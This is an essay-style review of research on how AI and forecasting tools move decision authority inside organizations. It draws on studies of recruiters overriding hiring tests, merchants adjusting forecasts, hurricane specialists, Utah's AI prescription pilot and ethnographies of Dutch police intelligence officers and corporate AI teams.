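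Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, distinguish technologies that increase managers' capacity to supervise from those that reduce their subordinates' need for supervision. They studied tools of the second kind, such as Jira, which teams use to share information and track tasks. Using job advertisements and online career profiles, they followed 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019 and compared changes at firms that adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't.

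After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3%. Job advertisements for non-managers also used 5–7% more of the words that the researchers linked to decentralized work. The advertisements are better evidence of decentralization than a count of managers, but they are still indirect, because they describe the recruits a firm wants, and the firm may not let those recruits decide much. The result also seems to contradict the finding on intranets, since Jira helps people communicate too. The results may differ because intranets made it easier to ask a superior, while these tools made it easier to ask a colleague.

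The same distinction applies to AI, although the tools in the Gulati study didn't make predictions. *Beyond automation* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a later article in which the same three researchers contrast systems that help managers monitor more people with systems that help colleagues coordinate among themselves. Both can flatten a firm, but only the second decentralizes it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, adds that the choice usually falls to whoever configures the AI agent, often a project team trying to solve a local problem. If he is right, the people who configure these agents may be moving authority up or down the hierarchy without executives having considered it.

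### What companies have reported since 2025

The data in all these studies predate generative AI, and the newer evidence is much weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was raising the ratio of individual contributors to managers to remove layers and speed up decisions. Fortune (2026) cited a 2024 prediction by the research firm Gartner that one in five businesses would use AI to reduce layers. The article also described tools that flag performance issues and summarize team data, which might let a skilled manager lead a dozen people effectively.

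*Unbundle the Manager*, a newsletter essay, cites another Gartner figure, that the average span of control has grown about 2.8-fold since 2017. Even if the figure is accurate, the growth started several years before generative AI came into wide use, so AI can't explain all of it.

Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at West Monroe, a consulting firm that advises companies on such changes, gave a more specific reason for removing middle managers. He told Fortune (2026) that chief executives now "know things as fast as anyone in the team" and so don't need a translator. This would centralize information, and might well lead firms to centralize decisions. But a chief executive who knows what 5,000 people are doing still can't decide everything for them, and some of the departed managers' decisions may go to their former subordinates.

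### Concentration is a different question

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that there is "already clear evidence" of economic decisions shifting towards the centre. Apart from the two retailers, most of their evidence is about market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees accounted for more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of sales in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that spend heavily on information technology have grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

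This evidence shows that large firms have become more important, but it shows little about who makes decisions inside them. Concentration rises when a chain buys 100 independent shops, even if the shops' managers still choose the stock. If the chain later moved ordering to head office, it would centralize those decisions without changing concentration.

Evidence on whether larger firms are more centralized is mixed. Bloom and colleagues found that larger firms and multinationals gave their plant managers more autonomy. *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, a study of who makes decisions about IT purchases, found that larger firms delegated less, and that most firms were neither fully centralized nor fully decentralized. The relationship between size and delegation may depend on the type of decision. AI can also make a firm larger without changing who makes its decisions. In related research,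 Babina and colleagues link the growth of AI-investing firms mainly to new products.

The timing also casts some doubt on better prediction as the cause of centralization. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) reports that "mom-and-pop" firms' share of American retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. Small shops were probably losing ground long before anyone could forecast a store's sales by computer, as cars, suburbs and bulk buying changed how people shopped.

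Concentration matters for Hayek's question about the whole economy. When an independent grocer closes and its customers go to Walmart, managers at Walmart's headquarters start deciding what those customers can buy, although neither firm has changed how it makes decisions. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe Independence, Iowa, where a new Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year. Total retail sales in the town rose by only $2.1 million, so Walmart probably took most of its sales from other local shops. A dozen businesses in the town closed over the next four years.

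They also show how prediction could weaken an independent retailer that stays open. In their example, a wholesaler and a retailer each have information the other needs, so they split the sales revenue equally. With their figures multiplied by 32 to avoid fractions, sales are 8, each side receives 4, and each side's effort costs it 1, leaving a gain of 3. Then the wholesaler gets a system that predicts local demand as well as the retailer can. It no longer has to bargain and can pay the retailer just enough to cover the cost of the work. Sales double to 16. The retailer still receives 4 but works twice as hard, at a cost of 4, so its gain falls to zero while the wholesaler's rises to 8. The retailer has lost all its bargaining power, and the gain has gone to the wholesaler's executives and owners.

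Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They leave it to future researchers to test whether firms centralize their decisions after adopting AI.

### What a direct test would measure

A good test would track who made particular decisions, such as how much stock to order, before and after a firm introduced a forecasting model. If some sites got the model earlier than others, researchers could compare them. Ideally, the firm would also choose at random whether each site's manager saw the forecasts or only headquarters did. This would show whether access to the forecasts matters as much as the theory suggests.

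Existing business records could supply much of the data. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) examines the LCBO, a Canadian alcohol retailer whose store managers make inventory decisions. Each manager tends to reorder when stock falls to a certain level and refill it to a higher one, but these levels vary between managers. The study uses these patterns to estimate what would happen if headquarters took over these decisions. If the levels became more alike after the chain installed a prediction model, store managers would probably be using less discretion.

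Researchers would still need to know why the levels had become more alike. Headquarters might have imposed them, or every manager might have chosen to follow the same forecast. A log of who proposed each order, who could change it and how often they did would help separate these cases. It should also record who set the model's objective, such as how much a lost sale counts relative to an unsold bottle. That could be an executive, a member of the model staff or the outside supplier, and none of the firm-level studies above distinguishes between them.

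*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests measuring how many decisions each supervisor makes and how long she spends reviewing them. It predicts that supervisors will at first manage more people as AI takes over routine work, but that this growth will stop if each subordinate still needs a certain amount of the supervisor's time for difficult choices. Researchers would have to record how hard the work was, because a firm may give its best supervisors the hardest cases, which would make AI look less helpful than it is.

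The test should also run long enough to include a bad year. The LCBO study cites Aghion and colleagues, who found that in 11 OECD countries, firms that delegated more to plant managers performed better during the Great Recession than similar, more centralized firms. A head office that took over ordering while demand was steady might have to give it back when the forecasts stopped working.

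## Who decides when the forecast and the expert disagree?

A head office can also leave ordering to its store managers and send them a forecast. The managers keep their formal authority, and on most days their orders don't change because they agree with the forecast. A manager keeps real authority if she can order what she likes, without trouble, when she thinks the forecast is wrong. If she needs permission to do so, or has stopped checking the forecast, she has lost some of that authority to whoever set up the system.

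Executives usually let experts override a forecast in the hope that they will use information the model lacks. But experts can also override it to follow a hunch or favour a friend. Most field studies measure how well people use overrides, which affects how long they are likely to keep the right to make them.

### Recruiters and the hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside supplier had developed an online test by working out which answers best predicted job performance. Its software rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whoever they preferred.

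The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare recruits hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The longer stays were valuable because the firms paid recruits through several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

Once the test was in place, 445 recruiters made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided this count by the most exceptions the recruiter could have made to get an exception rate, which averaged 22%. For example, if three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the recruiter hires one of each, she has put one yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have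 made six, so her exception rate is one-third.

Recruiters who overrode the test more often made worse hires. Among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with hires whose stays were 6–7% shorter. If recruiters overrode the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that these recruiters were choosing productive people who would soon move on.

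They also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, an estimate too imprecise to rely on. So the recruiters' worst overrides were those that favoured people with the lowest rating.

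This wasn't an experiment, and the data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions must be cases where the greens turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, so declined offers are less likely to explain it. The recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager hiring an engineer for her own team might do much better.

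Before the test, executives could not easily tell a shrewd recruiter from a prejudiced one, since both could say they had noticed something in the interview. With the ratings, executives could check each recruiter's exceptions against how long the recruits stayed. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could restrict exceptions, especially for the recruiters who make the most, or tie recruiters' pay more closely to results. Recruiters still had the right to choose, but executives now had evidence for taking that right away. Neither group controlled the criteria for a green rating, because the supplier kept its formula secret.

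### Merchants and the car-parts algorithm

An experiment gives better evidence because it randomly assigns whose choice is followed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A software tool flagged products that stores should stop stocking, but the merchants who manage the retailer's product range could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest.

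The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know that thousands of cars are reaching the age at which the part wears out. With an old part, the tool has years of data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give up on it.

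Merchants did much better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes how 24 merchants could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

It is a reasonable guess that people should correct a model's inputs and leave its output alone, but the two experiments involved different decisions, so the contrast between them doesn't prove it. A merchant who hears that a garage chain is about to place a large order can add that to the forecast, and the algorithm can then weigh the cost of holding stock consistently across products. This reverses the usual division of labour, in which the model predicts and the person judges. The merchants influence what the company expects to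 sell, but the executives or model staff who set the costs in the algorithm decide how much a missed sale matters.

The gains came from a small share of the products. In the web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank the 17,476 products by how much gross margin each brought in. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the net benefit from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. The changes clearly raised profits only in the top three-tenths, and below that they made no clear difference or reduced profits. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecast for 79% of those with low margins, almost as many as the 82% for those with high margins.

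An executive who read these results could end the merchants' adjustments for 70% of the range without losing profit. The merchants would then have a say over far fewer products, though these would be the ones the company cared about most.

### Why a good hunch can spoil a forecast

A merchant can know something useful about demand and still make a forecast worse by adjusting it too much. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100, the true figure will be 120, and the merchant rightly expects higher demand. Adding 30 to the forecast cuts the error from 20 to 10, but adding 50 increases it to 30.

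Kesavan and colleagues express this with a standard formula. Let ε be the algorithm's error, the forecast minus actual demand, and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the error after the change, a measure of how widely errors are scattered, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The merchants' changes add var(η) to the variance of the forecast errors. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the overall variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). At the spare-parts chain, the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and the covariance term subtracted about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

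Forecasters in other companies have a more mixed record. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments reduced bias and improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Incentives may explain the difference. A planner who would be blamed for an empty shelf always has a reason to raise forecasts, but she will probably lower one only when she has specific bad news, such as a lost customer.

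Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to whose forecast a company should use. Kesavan and colleagues point out that better forecasts may not bring higher profits. A merchant who forecasts slightly worse than the algorithm on 1,000 cheap gaskets but much better on ten expensive gearboxes may have poor average accuracy and still earn the company money.

Managers' overrides can also reduce profits in pricing. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found this in two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products but managers can step in. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received recommended prices. The managers kept the right to set a different price, but two changes the company made to draw their attention to revenue led them to follow the recommendations more often, and revenue rose.

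### The vending machines of Tokyo

All these companies could at least count on someone to carry out the final decision. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) worked with a Japanese drinks company whose workers fill its vending machines. He designed an algorithm that chose which drinks each machine should stock, updated its estimates after a week of sales and chose again. In simulations, the algorithm increased revenue.

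Revenue didn't rise in the field experiment, because on average the workers didn't follow the algorithm's advice. Their pay gave them a reason to sell more, but they said they didn't follow the advice mainly because of the extra work, according to a summary from Kawaguchi's university, HKUST (2022). The best performers were the most likely to ignore the algorithm.

Kawaguchi then asked workers how well they expected new drinks to sell and used their answers as the algorithm's starting estimates. This made workers somewhat more willing to follow its advice, and the high performers were now more likely to comply. They may have trusted the algorithm more because it took account of what they knew, or its advice may have moved closer to what they would have done anyway. Only the first explanation would mean that the algorithm had gained much influence.

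Workers who did use the algorithm tried it on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on busy ones. This makes sense if they knew the busy machines well and were unsure about the others.

These workers had considerable real authority, whatever their job descriptions said, because the executives relied on them to load the cans. The executives could buy a better forecast, but it couldn't affect sales unless the workers cooperated.

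### Replacing the manager or helping the analyst

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared an algorithm that took over a decision with a suggestion that did not. They ran the experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which case. At random, some analysts got their cases from a manager and others from an algorithm. Separately, the researchers attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases.

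The on-time completion rate was 5 percentage points lower for analysts whose cases were assigned by the algorithm, while the suggested dates raised the rate by about 4 points. Managers had been using their discretion to match cases to analysts, presumably drawing on information about both that the algorithm lacked. The agency could have treated that discretion as a gap for software to fill and learned only afterwards that it was useful.

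The algorithms in Peru and at the spare-parts chain each did one narrow job. A current language model can read the case file or the supplier's emails, so it may pick up some of what only the manager or merchant used to know. That should reduce the number of helpful overrides, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### Why leave the decision with the less accurate party?

Following an AI forecast over an expert can be a mistake even when the forecast is more accurate than the expert's best effort. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans built a theoretical model in 2020 to show why. As in Aghion and Tirole's theory, a person who expects others to overrule her has less reason to find anything out. An account from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey teaches, compares the danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

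This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the argument. A retailer's AI finds a good order for 85% of products and nothing useful for the rest. Each good order it finds is worth €100 to the firm. A buyer with the final say investigates every product and finds a good order for 80% of them, but hers are worth only €95 each because she slightly favours suppliers she likes. The AI alone would earn the firm an average of €85 per product, compared with €76 for the buyer.

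If the buyer has the final say, she uses the AI's order whenever she finds no good order herself. This adds 0.2 × 0.85 × 100 = €17, so the firm earns €93. If the firm gives the AI the final say, her work matters only for the 15% of products where the AI has no order to suggest. Suppose she cuts her effort in proportion and finds a good order for only 12% of products. Her contribution falls to 0.15 × 0.12 × 95, or about €1.70, and the firm earns just under €87.

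The firm should therefore let the buyer decide, even though she is worse than the AI in both respects. With these numbers, it should let the AI decide only once the AI can find a good order for about 95% of products.

Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that when an organization needs a person's effort, it is more likely to give her the authority, and may also spend less on making the AI reliable or choose a biased AI. The last two choices can encourage effort, because a buyer with an excellent fallback has little to gain from investigating, and one who dislikes what the AI would order has a good reason to look for something better.

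The example depends on the buyer having to investigate before she knows whether the AI will have an answer. If the firm could tell her in advance which 15% of products to work on, her work on them would always count. The AI could decide the rest, and the firm would earn 85 + 0.15 × 0.8 × 95, or about €96, which is more than under either of the other arrangements. So an organization that knows where its model is weak can take away most of an expert's decisions without discouraging her from working on the remainder. An organization that doesn't know may need to leave her in charge of everything, which gives some bargaining power to experts in fields where a model's mistakes are hard to predict.

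In the theory, executives leave the buyer in charge only as long as doing so serves the organization's interests.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the country's official hurricane forecasts, began using AI models in late June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

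DeepMind's model has also predicted storms' paths more accurately than the Center's official forecasts for two seasons running, according to Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the Center, in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to early September, its advantage was as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead, though it only matched the official forecasts on storms' strength. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin.

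The Center still issues the forecast. Dan Brown, its operations chief, explained why in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. Individual models can "wildly flip their tracks" from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones best capture a given storm and how to blend them. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to establish the storm's current structure, which Brown said an algorithm doesn't do. He thinks the specialist "becomes more important than ever".

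The results for storm paths don't support that. If the official forecast was less accurate than one of the models available to the specialists, they would have done better on average by copying that model. But nobody could be certain in June which model would be most accurate by September, though the previous season's results were a strong hint. An official forecast also has to be usable. If the predicted path moved between two states every six hours, evacuations would be very hard to plan, even if the forecast were slightly more accurate over the season.

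The specialists have probably lost some real authority over forecasts of a storm's path but kept more over forecasts of its strength, where their own reading of the aircraft data may matter more. Google shows its model's tracks on a dashboard, so a specialist who departs from them can expect others to notice. In 2026 the Center also added the model to some of the blends it uses as a starting point, so the model now influences forecasts even when nobody consults it separately.

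Google, the supplier in this case, has no right to issue the official forecast, and the Center has alternatives, including AI models from the European forecasting centre and the US National Weather Service. Brown named both DeepMind's model and the Center's own, HCCA, among the best-performing aids. A more accurate track forecast also doesn't determine what to do about the storm. Whoever orders an evacuation still has to weigh the risk of ordering one unnecessarily against the risk of ordering it too late.

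### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Formal authority is also moving in Utah. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The doctor's role shrinks in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

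In the first stage, the physician can veto any cream before the patient gets it. In the second, she can still correct every mistake, but the patient may already have started treatment. In the third, she can't correct prescriptions she never sees, and her job is closer to an auditor's.

The control a physician gets from checking a sample depends on the sample's size and on how common mistakes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, one in 100 is wrong, and the physician checks 20. About four patients a week would get the wrong treatment. Her sample would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one wrong prescription, so she would wait five or six weeks on average to see the first. If one in five were wrong, she would almost certainly see one in the first week. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a model that has become much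 worse, but it does little to protect individual patients.

The pilot limits harm by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and acne is a fairly safe condition for testing reduced supervision. But the pilot still moves most individual decisions from physicians to the company that runs the AI, within limits the state sets. The state could reverse this by requiring physicians to approve every prescription again, if enough of them are still willing to do the work.

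Hurricane specialists still make the final decision even though they have lost accuracy comparisons, while Utah's physicians are giving up decisions in a field where no such comparisons are regularly published. Cost probably explains the difference more than accuracy does. A few specialists can review every Atlantic storm, but a doctor's time accounts for most of the cost of an acne consultation.

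### Keeping the right and losing the decision

An expert can lose real authority without anyone changing the rules, and a more accurate model makes this more likely. The simplest reason is that she agrees with the model more often. A merchant who checks the forecast carefully and nearly always finds it right has lost influence in that her colleagues no longer need her opinion, but she would still catch a bad error.

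A merchant might also stop checking the forecasts. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, considers what happens if people's judgment gets worse as they oversee more kinds of situation, and suggests that real authority can pass to the machine through inattention. Like the regional director with 500 ordering plans to sign off, a merchant with too many forecasts to check will approve most of them unread. This was obviously dangerous when one forecast in five was wrong, but when only one in 200 is wrong, a busy person can approve forecasts unread for days before one turns out to be wrong.

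Blame can have the same effect on someone who is paying full attention. Suppose a forecaster's superiors blame her three times as much for a mistake if she made it by departing from the model, and that either she or the model is right. If she puts her own chance of being right at 70%, her expected blame is 0.9 if she departs from the model (a 30% chance of three units) and 0.7 if she follows it (a 70% chance of one unit). She will follow a forecast she believes is probably wrong, and will depart from it only if she is more than 75% sure. As the model's record improves, it seems more reasonable to ask people to justify their departures, which is likely to raise this threshold.

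A falling number of overrides is hard to interpret. The model may have improved, or staff may be too busy or too afraid to override it. Executives could distinguish these cases by occasionally inserting a recommendation they know to be wrong and seeing whether anyone objects. They could also compare overrides where staff have fresh information with those where they don't. If a hurricane specialist stopped departing from the model even when an aircraft had just sent back surprising readings, she would have little influence over the forecast despite her formal authority.

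The vending-machine workers could ignore a better forecast because the company needed them to act on it. A recruiter lacks that protection, because her firm's software could remove all the red applicants before she saw the list. She could still hire anyone left on it, but her exception rate would fall even though she hadn't changed her mind about any applicant.

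## Do the people who build and interpret models gain the influence experts lose?

If hiring software removes the red applicants before a recruiter sees the list, someone has chosen the cutoff for red, possibly a member of the model staff. Model staff don't necessarily gain the influence the recruiter loses, though. Everyone used the systems run by the computing departments Lucas studied, but managers still ranked those departments last for power.

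The best evidence comes from four ethnographic projects, in which researchers spent months or years inside workplaces observing the staff who build or interpret models. All four concern systems older than current language models, and the most recent fieldwork ended in December 2023. Three come from one research group at VU Amsterdam, so the four projects are not fully independent.

### The same scanner in two hospitals

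The usual precedent is Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two American hospitals that had bought identical CT scanners. Radiologists, who are doctors, had always outranked the technologists who operated the equipment, and they usually knew more about the images. The scanner disrupted this arrangement because experience with older machines was of limited use.

In one hospital, the technologists had worked with CT before and most of the radiologists hadn't, so the radiologists were learning from people they were supposed to direct. They began avoiding the scanner room, and the technologists took over more of the routine decisions. In the other hospital, the technologists were beginners and one radiologist had CT experience, so the radiologists kept giving the orders for much longer.

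Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, cites Barley's work among studies showing that people adopt the same technology in completely different ways depending on the context. Barley's work also fits Crozier's argument, because the scanner was a new source of uncertainty and influence went to whoever could already cope with it. A predictive model may have the same effect, since it removes some uncertainty about machines or customers but creates uncertainty about the model itself.

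### The account managers who played along

Pachidi, Berends and colleagues studied the sales department of a large telecoms company for two years (*Make way for the algorithms*, 2020). Its 100 account managers sold to other businesses and relied on knowing their customers personally. They took customers to lunch and sporting events and kept track of their families, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020). The company then brought in data scientists, who knew little about selling, to find sales opportunities in large sets of past records.

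The account managers disliked the new approach but didn't refuse it. They said they were using the algorithm's suggestions but kept selling as before. The data scientists hid how little the account managers used the system and told management it was a great success. Management believed them and fully introduced the system, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

Pretending did so much harm because it made the model look effective. Suppose an account manager makes ten sales in a month, all through people he already knew, but records four of them as leads from the model to look cooperative. His superiors would then credit the model with four sales, whereas they would have credited it with none if he had openly ignored it.

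Pachidi suggests that people often play along because they have no time to object or don't want to seem like bad colleagues. Each account manager also had little reason to be the one who complained, since all 100 would have shared the benefit of exposing a useless system.

The company stopped treating what the account managers knew about customers, such as their family news or what they said over lunch, as necessary. Pachidi and colleagues call this a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning the shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to find it out, and who has the authority to decide such questions. Nothing suggests that the sales records contained such details, so there is no reason to think the model had learned what the account managers knew. An expert can therefore lose influence without anyone codifying her knowledge, if the people above her come to believe that they can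 do without it.

The executives may be mistaken. The study warns that management made a radical change without real evidence that the new approach worked better than the old one. The data scientists gained influence because executives accepted their account of the results, which does not show that they predicted sales well.

### The police officers who replaced the predictions

At the Dutch police, the people who built the model gained very little influence. It went instead to a group of back-office staff who had never worked with an algorithm before. Waardenburg followed them at a station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, including 565 hours of observation. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* is the published version of the study.

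The police had developed their own Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into small squares and estimated the chance of a burglary, car theft or similar crime in each. Squares with a high enough estimate appeared in colour on a map. The data scientists who built it worked in a different building. The local police managers who decided where to send patrols never really looked at the map. "You lost me at http," one of them told a colleague who tried to explain.

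About 15 intelligence officers worked between these two groups. They used to look things up in police databases for officers who lacked access, which others at the station regarded as low-status work. Now they had to turn the map into something the managers could use, and their role changed in three steps.

At first they passed every prediction on to the managers. To prepare the weekly overview, they chose a time slot from a drop-down menu 168 times and typed each prediction into a document. The managers found the lists too long and ignored them.

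The officers then started to interpret the predictions. They asked patrol officers about the neighbourhoods on the map and searched the police databases for likely causes. They cut the overview from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 places to two. They also deleted predictions they thought made no sense and added details such as outdated locks or a suspect who had been active nearby. The managers liked this version and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

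In the last step, the officers stopped relying on CAS. They had a simple Excel tool built that sorted past crime reports but made no predictions, and they based their advice on it and their own judgment. By the end, they showed a single slide with a recommendation and no source. The managers often looked at their phones during the presentation and then sent patrols where the officers recommended. One officer said they now had "a seat at the table". The managers didn't know that the officers had replaced the predictions, and the head of the intelligence department wanted to keep it that way.

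So the managers kept the formal authority to allocate patrols, but much of the real authority passed to the intelligence officers. Patrol officers lost some discretion too. One recalled that a prediction used to be a hint to drive through an area, but now officers had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there.

It is unclear whether the intelligence officers deserved their influence, because nobody tested whether their advice was better than the map, or better than sending patrols where burglaries had happened the week before. While they were interpreting the predictions, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that burglars may have moved on to cybercrime. The station with the largest reduction is also likely to have had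 an unusually good year, or an unusually bad one before it.

The officers' position also depended on a model they no longer used. One manager said he followed the advice because people who understood CAS had thought about it. If he had opened the map and found that it didn't match the slide, the officers would have had to defend their own judgment, like any other expert.

### An explanation nobody supplied

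The officers had first tried to find out why CAS made particular predictions. One of them explained that patrols could drive around a square that was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

The data scientists gave them a list of the variables but no reasons for individual predictions, and maintained that the calculation probably went beyond human reasoning. This is surprising, because the system Waardenburg describes used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. It calculates a score by addition:

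log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the chance of a crime in the square, each x is one of 47 variables, such as the average house price or the time since the last burglary, and each b is a weight learned from past data. In an invented example, an ordinary square scores −5, a chance of about 0.7%. In another square, a recent burglary adds 1.6, expensive houses add 0.9 and another variable subtracts 0.3. These bring the score to −2.8 and the chance to about 5.7%, with the recent burglary contributing most.

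Anyone with the weights could have produced such a breakdown for every red square. One officer asked for this, even if it was "only a top three". It would have helped the officers choose between patrols and better locks, though it would not have shown what causes burglaries, and it can mislead when two variables nearly always move together. The obstacle was at least partly organizational, since the officers and data scientists met only about twice a year and the data scientists saw no need for the officers to understand the method.

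The data scientists were just as unreceptive when the officers found possible errors. The officers worked out that if a family came home at 18:00 to find that someone had broken in since 08:00, CAS counted the burglary as happening at 08:00. That would explain why it predicted so many burglaries for the morning. The data scientists replied that their method was the only scientifically proven one. They lost the chance to improve the model because they refused to depend on the officers' knowledge, and the officers learned to work without it.

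### Developers who needed the experts after all

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) follows a hiring project at a large international organization over two years. The developers at first wanted to exclude the knowledge of hiring experts so that the algorithm could learn from data alone. They then went back and forth between excluding and including that knowledge, and the result combined it with what the algorithm learned from data.

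van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, describe in more detail what appears to be the same project. They spent 726 hours over seven months at a consumer-goods company they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee posts. An outside supplier provided computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness. More than 350 trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees played them, and the algorithm then scored new applicants by how closely they resembled the top performers.

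MultiCo chose those 40 people by their appraisal scores. If their managers gave those scores, as is usual, the algorithm learned what a good employee was from the kind of human opinion it was supposed to replace. More data on applicants would not have removed the need for that opinion, because someone would still have had to decide who counted as a good employee.

The human resources (HR) team also kept control of how the company used the scores. Recruiters selected applicants by hand after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and they didn't use its ratings of video interviews because they thought the ratings were unreliable. Senior managers made the final choice. After the launch, HR stopped following the fixed cut-off, and managers overruled some of the scores. The data scientists complained that people were using the system incorrectly but couldn't make anyone use it differently.

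HR probably gained the most. Its staff had long tried to stop managers from rejecting people for vague reasons such as "culture fit". The trial of the games suggested that managers preferred extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers, who had championed the model and now interpreted it, raised this at every final selection panel, and senior managers were enthusiastic. Data from forty people is weak evidence of what makes a good employee, but the finding gave HR an argument that was harder to dismiss than its own opinion.

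van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, draws on three years with a hiring-AI supplier and its main client, and concludes that the technology standardized work and added to the ways people produced knowledge. That is a more modest change than the developers had planned.

### Two projects at a fashion company

The clearest comparison comes from one company where the same developers succeeded once and failed once. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran studied these developers from October 2019 to December 2023 at a multinational they call Weave. The AI team reported directly to the chief operating officer and grew from ten people to more than fifty, but it had no authority over the employees whose knowledge it needed and couldn't even require them to attend a meeting.

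The first project concerned ten allocators, who decided how to distribute about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. They all worked for one manager, who told each of them to make time for interviews with the developers. The allocators cooperated and gave detailed suggestions. They had a sales forecast but often overrode it because it was poor. One told the developers that if they had perfect forecasts, "you wouldn't need us anymore… But you don't!"

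The developers replaced the method behind the forecast with a neural network but left the screen looking the same. A trial with a few allocators went well, and by early 2022 all allocators had the new version. The developers presented their success to the chief executive and shareholders. A footnote reports that the number of allocators had roughly halved by December 2023.

The second project was meant to improve staff scheduling in the stores. This time there were about 180 store managers under 36 district managers, and nobody could introduce the developers to all of them. The developers picked nine and reached five. These managers saw scheduling as a minor chore among many and gave it little attention.

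People also disagreed about what a good schedule was. The finance team wanted to keep payroll low relative to sales. District managers wanted enough staff for the expected number of visitors. Store managers wanted to give their most senior salespeople a full 40 hours to keep them motivated. The finance team already had a spreadsheet that capped hours, but one store manager admitted entering random numbers until the spreadsheet showed the target. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week with a limit of 1,814.

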